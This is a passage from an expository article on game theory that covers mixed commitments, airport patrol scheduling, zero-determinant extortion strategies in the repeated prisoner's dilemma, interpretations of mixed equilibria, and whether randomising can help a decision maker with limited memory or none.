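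The gain comes partly at the follower's expense. The follower gets 0.5 on average, compared with 1 in simultaneous play. Unlike a player who mixes in matching pennies, the leader strictly prefers the mixture to both Up and Down, which theories of consistent preference do not normally allow. The averaging argument from rock-paper-scissors does not apply because the follower's choice depends on the leader's commitment. Committing to Up yields the leader 1 and committing to Down yields 2, but the even mixture yields more because the follower still plays Right even though the leader plays Up half the time.

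The commitment must bind the leader. Once the follower has settled on Right, Up earns the leader 3 and Down earns 2, so a leader free to cheat would always play Up. A follower who expected this would go back to Left. A single play of Up doesn't prove cheating, so the follower needs either a long record of play or a way to check the random draw.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best commitment in a two-player game. For each action of the follower, a linear program finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response. The leader then picks the mixture with the highest payoff. In the example, the follower plays Left only if u is at least one half. The leader can get at most 1 when the follower plays Left, and at most 2.5 when the follower plays Right. The problem becomes computationally hard with three players, or when the leader does not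 know which of several types of follower it faces. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, also let the leader promise payments that depend on the outcome.

In a two-player zero-sum game, committing to a strategy gains a player nothing over equilibrium play, because the opponent's best response never gives that player more than the value of the game.

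### Security patrols

Security patrols are a natural application because police must choose their patrols first and an attacker can watch them. Suppose the police can guard one of two airport terminals, A and B, each day. If the attacker strikes an unguarded terminal, the payoffs are 2 for the attacker and −5 for the police at A, and 1 and −1 at B. If the terminal is guarded, both sides get 0.

If the police guard A with probability g, the attacker expects 2(1 − g) from attacking A and g from attacking B. These are equal at g = 2/3. In the simultaneous equilibrium, the police guard A two thirds of the time, the attacker chooses A one time in six, and the police lose 0.83 on average. If the police instead commit publicly to guarding A just over two thirds of the time, the attacker strictly prefers B and the police lose about 0.67 on average. They would lose 1 by guarding A every day and 5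 by guarding B every day.

The patrols are almost the same in both cases. The police do better because the attacker has seen the odds and always chooses the less damaging target. Real attackers can only estimate those odds. Someone who watches for 30 days will typically misjudge the two-thirds chance that A is guarded by about nine percentage points, so the police would want a margin. If they guarded A three quarters of the time, their expected loss would be 0.75, still less than in the simultaneous equilibrium.

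Milind Tambe's research group used these ideas to build a scheduling system for Los Angeles International Airport, where police began using it in 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The underlying work addressed the hard case in which police do not know what type of attacker they face. Paruchuri and colleagues measured how quickly a computer could find the best commitment, and their method was much faster than converting the problem into one large table of payoffs. Usable schedules required that speed, but it is not evidence of fewer attacks. Attacks on airports are so rare that many years without one at a single airport would prove little. The calculated advantage also depends on the designers' guesses about what attackers want.

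### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, a player can commit to probabilities that depend on what happened in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, but two players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

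In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies *zero-determinant strategies* because each one makes a certain determinant in the proof equal to zero. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

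In one example, a player (the extortioner) ensures that their own *surplus* is three times their opponent's. A player's surplus is the amount by which their score exceeds the 1 point from mutual defection.

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × opponent's | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
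| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a proof that needs no determinants. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the extortioner's average cooperation falls from 1 to 22/26 in the round after mutual cooperation, a change of −4/26. After the other three outcomes, the changes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. Each of the four changes is 1/26 of the corresponding number in the fourth column.

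Over a long game, the average change in the probability of cooperation must be zero, because the probability cannot go above 1 or below 0. The fourth column therefore also averages zero, which means that the extortioner's average surplus is three times the opponent's. In this argument, the opponent's strategy affects only how often each outcome occurs. A longer memory does not help the opponent either.

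The opponent can still choose how large both surpluses are. An opponent who always defects soon drives both scores down to 1. One who always cooperates gets the best score available, 1.91, and gives the extortioner 3.73, which is more than the 3 points from constant mutual cooperation. In that case the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11.

This kind of extortion requires randomness. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is also a zero-determinant strategy and involves no randomness, but it only makes the two scores equal. With the payoffs used here, under Press and Dyson's formulas, any player who demands more than an equal share must randomise after mutual cooperation. The extortioner does not need to keep the four probabilities secret, because even an opponent who knew them would have no better reply than to cooperate every time.

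Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score at any chosen level between 1 and 3. For example, a player who cooperates with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.97 after being the only one to cooperate, 0.02 after being the only one to defect and 0.01 after mutual defection gives any opponent an average score of 2. No such strategy lets players fix their own scores.

Press and Dyson simulated opponents who kept making small changes that raised their own score. They show ten runs with an extortion factor of 5, which differ in how easily the opponent could change each of the four probabilities. In all ten, the extortioner ended with the maximum score of 3.94 and the opponent with 1.59. They noted that an opponent who believes the extortioner could change strategy may instead refuse to cooperate, accepting a lower score now in the hope of a fairer deal later. This resistance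 achieves nothing if the extortioner has left the strategy running unattended.

### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports a test of this on 60 students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without being told whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Each point was worth 10 euro cents. Two programs were extortionate, and the stronger enforced the same factor of 3 as the example above, but with different probabilities: it cooperated 69 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 54 per cent of the time after it alone had defected, and never otherwise. The other two were *generous*: they enforced a similar relation, but measured it from the mutual-cooperation score of 3, so that when scores fell short of 3, the program's fell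 further than the student's.

Both extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory predicts, while the generous programs scored less than theirs. But the generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents a round, more than the 20.8 cents for mild extortion and 19.2 for strong extortion. The students cooperated 34 per cent of the time against extortion and 68 per cent against generosity. A third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

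Because of this refusal, students facing the strong extortioner averaged about 13 cents a round, when they could have expected about 19 by always cooperating. Cooperating 10 per cent less often cost the program 2.9 cents a round and the student 1.1 cents. More than half of all participants said a concern for equality had affected their decisions. An alternative explanation is that 60 rounds were too few to learn what paid best against an opponent who randomises. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski doubted this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial incentives.

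A second experiment casts some doubt on that conclusion. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran the strong extortionate and strong generous programs against 64 students for 500 rounds, and told the students they were playing a computer. This time the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. The students cooperated at similar rates with both, 68 per cent against extortion and 65 per cent against generosity. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100.

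Xu and colleagues changed both the length of the game and what the players knew about their opponent, so it is unclear which change mattered. Neither experiment is decisive, but together they fit the idea that people resist extortion for a while, especially when they may be dealing with another person, and that many give in when resistance keeps failing.

Extortion between people seems to depend on their bargaining positions. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, and the 13 of them who behaved extortionately earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1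 cents for the 16 who did not. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones, and earned more overall only because of a €10 bonus.

### Extortioners against each other

Extortion also does badly against itself. If two players each enforce a factor of 3, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Both players therefore get the 1 point from mutual defection. This matters in evolutionary models, where successful strategies spread and so meet copies of themselves more often.

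*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) matched the zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points against Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The zero-determinant player wins every direct contest, by about 2.45 to 2. But it also holds copies of itself to 2, while two Pavlov players cooperate and get 3 each. In the model, Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting proportion tested.

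Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund reached a similar conclusion for extortion in large populations, although they found that extortioners can help cooperation get started by displacing players who always defect. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous zero-determinant strategies do much better and can come to dominate an evolving population. A strategy's success also depends heavily on its opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found that none did well in every setting.

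The evolutionary objection is weaker when extortioners do not have to play each other. In very small populations, beating a rival matters more than scoring well overall, and extortion can survive. It can also last when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, the population that evolved more slowly, the hosts, came to extort the faster one and received more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. Adapting slowly helped the hosts because, had they adapted quickly, they would have started to defect against the cooperators they had created and lost their cooperation.

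## Why a player would mix between equally good actions

Game theorists predict that the courier will take road A on two trips in seven, which are the courier's best odds. But when the ambusher also plays the equilibrium odds, the courier gets through 78.6 per cent of the time on either road. Against this ambusher, the courier would do just as well by taking A every day, taking B every day or choosing between them with any other odds.

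### The indifference puzzle

The same problem arises in every mixed equilibrium. The argument has three premises:

1. Every action in the mixture has the same expected payoff. If one did worse than another, the player could earn more by moving its probability to the better one.
2. The expected payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. If those are equal, every way of mixing the same actions earns the same.
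3. A player has a reason to prefer one strategy to another only if it has a higher expected payoff.

No player therefore has a positive reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. Zollman (2020) concludes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that standard decision theory permits a player to randomise between equally good actions but never requires it. Tossing a coin does not break the tie, because it adds endless options that are exactly as good, such as using a fair coin or a slightly biased one.

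The first two premises are simple mathematics. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject the third premise, change the game so that the payoffs are no longer exactly equal, or deny that players choose the probabilities.

The probabilities do matter to the equilibrium. If the courier always took A, the ambusher would always watch A. Each player's probabilities have to keep the *other* player indifferent. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Lecture 14* (2001), two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The first friend gets 2 if they meet at Bach and 1 if they meet at Stravinsky, the second gets 1 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky, and both get 0 if they miss each other. In the mixed equilibrium, the first friend picks Bach two thirds of the time and the second picks it one third of the time. If the first friend came to value Bach at 10 instead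 of 2, the first friend's equilibrium probabilities would stay the same, while the second friend's chance of picking Bach would fall to one in eleven. It is hard to believe that real friends would behave like this.

### Probabilities that others can see or learn

The puzzle does not arise when opponents observe a player's probabilities before they act, as with the mixed commitments of the previous section, because the player then has a reason to prefer one mixture to another. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of tax audits. Suppose cheating saves a taxpayer $100 if nobody checks and costs $400 if somebody does. Cheating then pays on average as long as the chance of an audit is below 20 per cent. A tax authority that openly audits 21 per cent of returns will deter every taxpayer who makes this calculation, while one that audits 19 per cent will deter none of them.

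Opponents may also learn the probabilities from experience. Zollman describes how the poker professional Annie Duke played Erik Seidel, who knew her game well. Whenever she tried to adapt, he adapted faster. She switched to a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and beat him. One match is weak evidence that the switch caused the win, but the reasoning behind the switch is sound. Two actions that are worth the same in a single hand may not be worth the same over many hands, because the opponent learns from each one.

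Even then, a player only needs to be unpredictable to the opponent. Zollman notes that poker players can let their decisions depend on how much money an opponent has or how long they have been at the table. An opponent who does not know what the decisions depend on may never work out the rule.

### Mixing as protection

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern saw mixing as a form of concealment. A courier who always takes A does as well against the equilibrium ambusher as one who mixes, but does much worse if the ambusher finds out. A courier who uses the 2/7 mixture does equally well whether or not the ambusher finds out. On this view, the third premise is false, because safety is a reason to choose one strategy over another with the same expected payoff.

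That reason does not count in standard decision theory, as Zollman points out. Under that theory, a courier should form a belief about how likely the ambusher is to watch each road, then maximise the expected payoff. If the courier believes the probability for A is exactly 3/7, all odds of taking each road are equally good; otherwise, one road is strictly better. A courier who thinks the ambusher might discover the odds can include that possibility in the calculation, but must then explain how the ambusher would discover them. A coin toss also gives no protection against someone who learns the chosen road by bribing the dispatcher on the morning of the trip.

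Outside zero-sum games, a player's safest mixture may differ from their equilibrium mixture. In the original concert game, the first friend can guarantee an average payoff of 2/3 only by choosing Bach one third of the time, but in the mixed equilibrium they choose it two thirds of the time.

Osborne and Rubinstein also doubt that people usually set out to choose at random. They say that a child playing matching pennies with fingers is more likely to be guessing the other child's choice, or trying to mislead them, than choosing at random.

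### Small private differences

In poker, the random deal can replace a coin flip, as it does for the bettor who bluffs with a fixed half of the losing hands. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed this in 1949 for a simple kind of poker, and Zollman gives an even simpler version. Each player puts in $1 and receives a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The responder's number is face up and the bettor's is hidden. The bettor can check or bet $2, and the higher number wins unless the responder folds to a bet. If the responder shows 0.6, the bettor should bet with everything above 0.6 and bluff with a third of the numbers below it, which can be all the numbers below 0.2.

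In 1973 John Harsanyi extended this idea to games without cards. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly each time they play, for reasons only that player knows. In matching pennies, for example, each player might have a liking for heads worth between −1 and +1 cent, with all values equally likely. Each player knows their own liking in this round, but only the range of the other's.

Suppose the mismatcher shows heads whenever her liking is positive, which is half the time. Heads and tails then earn the matcher the same money on average, so the matcher also shows heads whenever the matcher's own liking is positive. The mismatcher is then in the same position. This is an equilibrium in which both players have a definite reason for every choice and nobody tosses a coin, though each player's choices look to the other exactly like tosses of a fair coin.

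The likings do not have to be balanced. Suppose they run from −1 to +2 cents, so that players like heads two thirds of the time. If the mismatcher followed her liking, she would show heads in two thirds of the rounds, and a matcher could profit by always showing heads. In equilibrium, both players therefore show heads only when their liking exceeds about half a cent. The table shows the results for likings of different sizes.

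| Range of the private liking for heads | Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| −$1 to +$2 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| −10 to +20 cents | 51.3% | 48.9% |
| −1 to +2 cents | 50.1% | 49.9% |

(Zollman works through the same case, but his formula uses the probability of falling below the cut-off instead of above it. The limit is one half either way.)

Harsanyi's *purification theorem* generalises this result. In almost every game, each mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in pure strategies as independent private differences of this kind shrink to zero. This explains how equilibrium odds could arise without anybody aiming for them. It is less useful as a defence of mixing, because it shows that a player can get the benefits without randomising.

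Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a related interpretation, in which choices depend on a private factor that does not affect the payoffs. They find it hard to accept that deliberate behaviour depends on irrelevant factors, because people usually give reasons for their choices. Harsanyi's account avoids this objection because the players' preferences, however slight, are part of their payoffs.

Two of their other criticisms also apply to his players. The first is that the behaviour is fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on his breakfast, they may change with the price of eggs. Suppose the mismatcher's likings shift from the balanced range to between −1 and +2 cents, and she still shows heads whenever her liking is positive. A matcher who notices will gain 33 cents a round, although her average liking has risen by only half a cent. The second criticism is that economists who use mixed equilibria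 rarely say what the hidden factors are. Rubinstein argued in 1991 that a good model should describe the relevant factors as the people involved perceive them, which a model that relies on an unspecified mood hardly does.

Hidden causes may also be shared between players. Consider another game from the lecture, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
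| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium each player averages 4.67. Suppose the day is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or wet. The row player can tell only whether it is sunny, and plays Bottom if it is and Top if it isn't. The column player can tell only whether it is wet, and plays Right if it is and Left if it isn't. Neither could do better by ignoring the signal, they average 5 each, and they never end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. Someone who did not know about the weather would see two players who seemed to act at random yet always avoided the worst outcome.

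### A population of fixed players

Osborne describes a population in which half the players always show heads and the other half always show tails. No individual player has to use the right probabilities, so the puzzle does not arise. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that the players could even be animals or flowers.

It is difficult to explain why the proportions would stay the same. Osborne and Rubinstein say that this interpretation needs an account of the evolutionary forces, and they give an example, similar to rock-paper-scissors with a reward for ties, where evolution does not support the equilibrium. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.3 for each player, and everybody chooses each action a third of the time, which scores 0.1 on average. A few mutants who always play rock will also average 0.1 against the others, but will score 0.3 when they meet each other. They do slightly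 better than everyone else, so their numbers grow and the population moves away from the equilibrium.

The reading also requires opponents who do not recognise each other. The courier meets the same ambusher every day, so a courier who always took road A would soon be caught.

Sometimes whoever makes the rules has a reason to want players to mix. Zollman discusses a bar that is pleasant unless it gets too crowded. The right number of people would come if some always went and others always stayed at home, but that rule is complicated to announce and seems unfair. Everyone can follow the rule "Go with this probability". A community might therefore have good reason to adopt it, even though no member has any particular reason to obey once the others do.

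### A mixture in the opponent's mind

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) develop a view on which players do not randomise. Each player chooses a definite action, and the mixture describes what the *other* players think that player might do, which they call a *conjecture*. The courier may already have settled on road B, and 2/7 is the probability the ambusher gives to road A.

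With two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs and the other's conjecture, and knows that the other is rational. Suppose the ambusher thinks the courier might take A. The ambusher knows that the courier is rational and knows what the courier expects, so A must be a best response to that expectation. The same is true of every other action that either player considers possible. Each conjecture therefore assigns probability only to best responses to the other, which is the condition for a mixed equilibrium.

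With three players, an equilibrium is not guaranteed even if all of them are rational and know each other's conjectures. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two people play matching pennies while a third chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they do not. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player should refuse it. But the third player could think that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and still believe there is a 75 per cent chance of a match. The bet is then worth 2.25, so a rational third player takes it, and the result is not an equilibrium. To exclude such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that differences in belief come only from differences in information. They also assume that the conjectures are *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows them,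 everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

It is not obvious how anybody could know another person's conjecture so exactly. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the statistics on customers that the salesman relies on, though they do not want to make too much of it. The handbook chapter *epistemic game theory* objects that the assumptions behind such results are often very strong and hard to see as a justification for equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger wanted to describe what players do and believe, not to say why players act as they do or how they should act.

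Osborne and Rubinstein object that this reading predicts very little, because it implies only that each player will choose some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In the courier game both roads are best responses, so the reading predicts only that the courier will take one of them.

Rubinstein nevertheless endorsed a broader use of the word "strategy" that fits this reading fairly well. He held that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. A strategy in this sense can include probabilities that nobody ever acts on.

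### Combining concealment and uncertainty

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine the idea of concealment with Harsanyi's private information. In their model, each player has a private estimate of how likely the opponent is to find out the player's own mixed strategy. Reny and Robson show that, in two-person games, equilibria that meet some technical conditions can be approximated by ones in which almost every type of player strictly prefers their choice to any alternative.

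In matching pennies, a small chance of being found out can give a player a strict reason to mix. Suppose the mismatcher sees a 1 per cent chance that the matcher will learn her probabilities, and otherwise expects the matcher to show heads and tails equally often. If she shows heads 60 per cent of the time, she will lose an average of 20 cents a round if found out and break even if not, an expected loss of 0.2 cents. Only mixing evenly avoids an expected loss, but the loss is so small that a slight taste for heads could outweigh it.

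Players with different fears may choose different odds. Reny and Robson therefore interpret an equilibrium mixture as partly the player's deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which odds the player will use. They show that some deliberate randomising is involved whenever best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies.

### What an observer would see

Each reading gives a different account of why a record of play varies.

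| Reading | What an individual does | Why the record varies |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Draws an action at random | The result of the draw |
| Private differences | Follows a fixed rule | Changes in payoffs that the observer cannot see |
| Population | Always takes the same action | Differences between people |
| Belief | Chooses a definite action | It need not vary; the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty |
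| Reny and Robson | May draw at random, with odds that depend on a private estimate | The draw, and differences in the estimate |

Suppose a mismatcher shows heads in about half of 1,000 rounds, with no visible pattern. She could be tossing a coin or following her likings. If she is following her likings, an observer who could measure them would predict every move. Her choices would then vary because her likings differed between rounds, and she would be responding to them in the same way every time.

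An experimenter could try to separate these two explanations by secretly paying her an extra 5 cents for each round in which she shows heads. If she mixes because of private likings that never exceed a cent either way, and she believes the matcher is still equally likely to show either side, she should show heads every time. If she mixes for protection, she should keep tossing a fair coin as long as she thinks the chance of being found out is above 2.5 per cent. Below that, the bonus is worth more than the protection, so she should show heads every time in this case as well.

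## Whether randomising can help when there is no opponent

In matching pennies, a player tosses a coin to keep an opponent from predicting the next move. Many choices involve no opponent. Suppose someone must guess the colour of each card drawn from a deck that is 70 per cent blue and 30 per cent red, with the full deck reshuffled before every draw. Always guessing blue is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas guessing blue on a random 70 per cent of draws and red on the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

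### The convexity argument

The averaging argument from rock-paper-scissors applies to all choices of this kind. A mixture's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of its component plans, so at least one of those plans does as well as the mixture or better.

Bayesian decision theorists hold that people should attach a probability to everything they are unsure of. They conclude from the argument that nobody ever needs to randomise, and that randomising between plans of unequal value is a mistake.

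The argument gets its name from a mathematical property. A way of valuing strategies is *convex* if it never rates a mixture above the average of its components. As Icard (2019) points out in *Why Be Random?*, anyone who claims that randomising is strictly better must be using a valuation that is not convex. Expected payoff is convex, provided that:

- the world does not react to the way the agent chooses;
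- the agent has a probability for every relevant state of the world;
- every random way of behaving amounts to drawing, at the start, one fixed plan that the agent could have carried out anyway.

### A debate about noise

Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about artificial intelligence, defended the argument against an apparent mathematical counterexample in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He discussed a program that combines the yes-or-no predictions of several other programs, called "experts". Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round the program gives the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

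If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, the program makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A second version answers at random, with the probability of yes equal to the share of the total weight held by experts who answer yes. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom is wrong ten times, the first version makes at most 33 mistakes, and the second makes at most about 19 on average.

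Yudkowsky explained that both limits describe the worst case. The first version does worst when experts with slightly more than half the weight are wrong whenever it errs, and every expert is right whenever it succeeds. Only someone who could foresee the program's answers would choose such a series of questions. The proof of the random version's better limit assumes that this person cannot foresee the random numbers, and the limit would not hold if they could.

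Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the first version would do better on ordinary problems, where nobody picks the questions maliciously. If three quarters of the weight is behind yes, and yes is right three quarters of the time, the first version is right 75 per cent of the time and the random one 62.5 per cent. He did not report a test, but the arithmetic is the same as for the deck of cards.

His one exception was an opponent who is smarter and knows how one chooses. He thought it wise to randomise against such an opponent, though only to stop the opponent's intelligence from mattering. He was more suspicious of randomness in other cases. According to a summary of his earlier post *Worse Than Random*, a system that improves when someone adds randomness must have been doing worse than random before, and anyone who can see this should be able to build a better system without randomness. A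 commenter on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* objected that a good fixed choice may exist without anybody being able to find it.

Steinhardt (2014) replied in *The Power of Noise*. He accepted the convexity argument for anyone who assigns probabilities to everything, but argued that people should sometimes work without them. He also thought Yudkowsky's exception was too narrow, since a player who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors has reason to randomise even if the opponent is only somewhat better.

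Several of his other examples involve no opponent. In one, a seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500, so no ordinary sale is possible. The buyer can instead pay $450 for a 50 per cent chance of getting the object, which gives each of them an expected gain of $50. The convexity argument still holds for each person separately. The buyer would rather pay $450 and certainly get the object, and the seller would rather take the $450 and certainly keep it. The lottery is useful because both have to consent, and neither would agree to the outcome the other prefers. The convexity argument doesn't cover this because it compares strategies by a single person's payoff.

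Another example is the randomised trial. To find out whether a training programme raises earnings, researchers randomly assign people to the programme or to a comparison group. If the groups are large, this makes it unlikely that an unnoticed difference between them explains the result. A Bayesian can answer that researchers should instead balance the groups on whatever traits they think matter. In Icard's example, two of four participants have the only trait that could affect the outcome. The researcher should put one of them in each group, which a completely random split into pairs would fail to do a third of the time. But this answer assumes that the researcher knows which traits matter, and researchers often run experiments because nobody does. Trials also have to convince other people, who may distrust any assignment the researcher picked by hand, so their response can depend on how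 the assignment was chosen.

Steinhardt's third example is software. A programmer who writes a sorting routine cannot know what lists other people will feed it, so a guarantee for every list is more useful than good performance on an assumed distribution. He also mentioned an open problem in computer science, which is whether every problem that a fast randomised algorithm solves with high probability on any input can also be solved by a fast deterministic one. Most researchers believe it can, which favours Yudkowsky's side, but nobody has proved it.

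### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the example of a man in a bar who is planning his drive home along a highway. To get home, he must take the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

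He has only two pure strategies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Now suppose that he continues with probability p each time, with a fresh random draw at each intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, the second with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². His expected payoff is

0 × (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gives him 1.25, which is better than either pure strategy.

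The convexity argument fails here because the driver's behaviour is not a mixture of pure strategies available to him. At p = 2/3 he continues and then exits two times in nine, which he never does under any of those pure strategies. If he used a mixed strategy in the usual sense, tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing, he could not average more than 1. Game theorists call a rule with a separate draw at each decision a *behavioural strategy*. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, originally due to Isbell in 1957, that a behavioural strategy can beat every pure strategy only if the decision maker may face the same decision twice without knowing it.

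A defender of the convexity argument can reply that the gain comes from the driver's bad memory. With a working memory, or a pebble to move from one pocket to the other, he would continue once, then exit, and earn 4. The coin helps him less than the pebble would, and he does not need a random device, only something that can differ between the two intersections. If a third of number plates are divisible by three, he could exit whenever the number on the car ahead is. This fixed rule also earns 4/3, as long as he sees unrelated cars at the two intersections.

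The reply is correct, but the argument still fails for a driver without a pebble because, given his memory, he strictly prefers a random rule to every deterministic plan.

The example became famous for what Piccione and Rubinstein called a paradox. Suppose the driver decides in the bar always to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2, and he wants to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that a similar conflict arises if he plans to continue with probability 2/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry denied that there was any inconsistency, arguing that the driver can decide only what to do at the intersection in front of him and must take his behaviour at the other one as given.

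If he follows the 2/3 rule, three fifths of the intersections where he stops to think are first ones. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, because a driver who continues past the first intersection can expect 2 from there. So on the road he is indifferent between exiting and continuing, like players in a mixed equilibrium, although he had a definite reason to prefer the rule in the bar.

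### Identical agents

Isbell thought of such a decision maker as an organisation whose members have the same aims and instructions. The members may also act at the same moment. Suppose two identical search robots run the same program and cannot communicate. Three people are trapped at site A and one at site B, and one robot can rescue everybody at a site.

Any program that names a definite site sends both robots there, so the best pure program rescues three people. If each robot goes to A with probability p, drawn independently, the expected number rescued is

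3p² + 4 × 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 6p − 4p².

The expected number of people rescued is highest at p = 3/4, where it is 3.25. The same premise fails here as for the driver, because one instruction governs two actions and no definite instruction makes them differ. A single coin toss that both robots could see would not help, since they would still go to the same place. Serial numbers would be better than any coin, because the programmer could send the robot with the lower number to A and the other to B, and everybody would be rescued.

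In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a similar use of labels. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa had proposed treating the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. If both must exit with the same probability, their expected payoff is at most 4/3. If one always exits and the other always continues, it is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the driver cannot do this because he cannot tell which of the two agents he is.

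### Randomness in place of memory

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, suggested that the need for randomisation "presumably lies in the imperfection of actual people". Icard tried to identify which imperfections matter. He found two good reasons to randomise when the choice does not affect the state of the world. One is that the agent has run out of time to think, and the best option it has found so far happens to be random. This is hard to dispute, but randomising is then only a stopgap, since more thought might still produce a better fixed choice.

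The other is limited memory, which applies even to someone who can think for as long as necessary before acting. Icard's example is a guesser who watches a series of coin tosses. The coin lands heads either 99 or 90 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. After each toss the guesser must say which coin it is. Anyone who could count the tails would soon be almost certain, since 500 tosses should produce about 5 tails with the first coin and about 50 with the second. But this guesser can remember only the current guess.

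The natural fixed rule is to guess "99" until the first tail, then "90" for ever. After 100 tosses, this is right about 68 per cent of the time. But the 99 per cent coin also produces a tail eventually, and from then on the guess stays wrong. The rule is right 57 per cent of the time after 200 tosses and hardly better than chance after 500. A rule that goes back to "99" after every head is right only 54.5 per cent of the time.

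A random rule does much better. The guesser switches to "90" on a tail, as before, but goes back from "90" to "99" on a head with a probability of only about 3 per cent. With the 99 per cent coin, tails are so rare that the guesser usually returns to "99" before the next one, while with the 90 per cent coin another tail usually comes first. The guesser is right about 77 per cent of the time, however long the series. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved around 1970 that this rule is the best possible with so little memory.

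The guesser is also a counterexample to the principle in *Worse Than Random*. The fixed rules were never worse than random guessing, yet adding randomness improved on them. The improvement doesn't indicate that a better fixed rule exists, because none is possible with only two memory states.

Icard explains the failure using a result by Harold Kuhn. An agent with unlimited memory could imitate a randomising agent by making all the random draws in advance and following them as a plan. The convexity argument then applies to the set of possible plans. A guesser with two memory states cannot store a plan for 500 tosses, so it cannot imitate a randomising agent this way.

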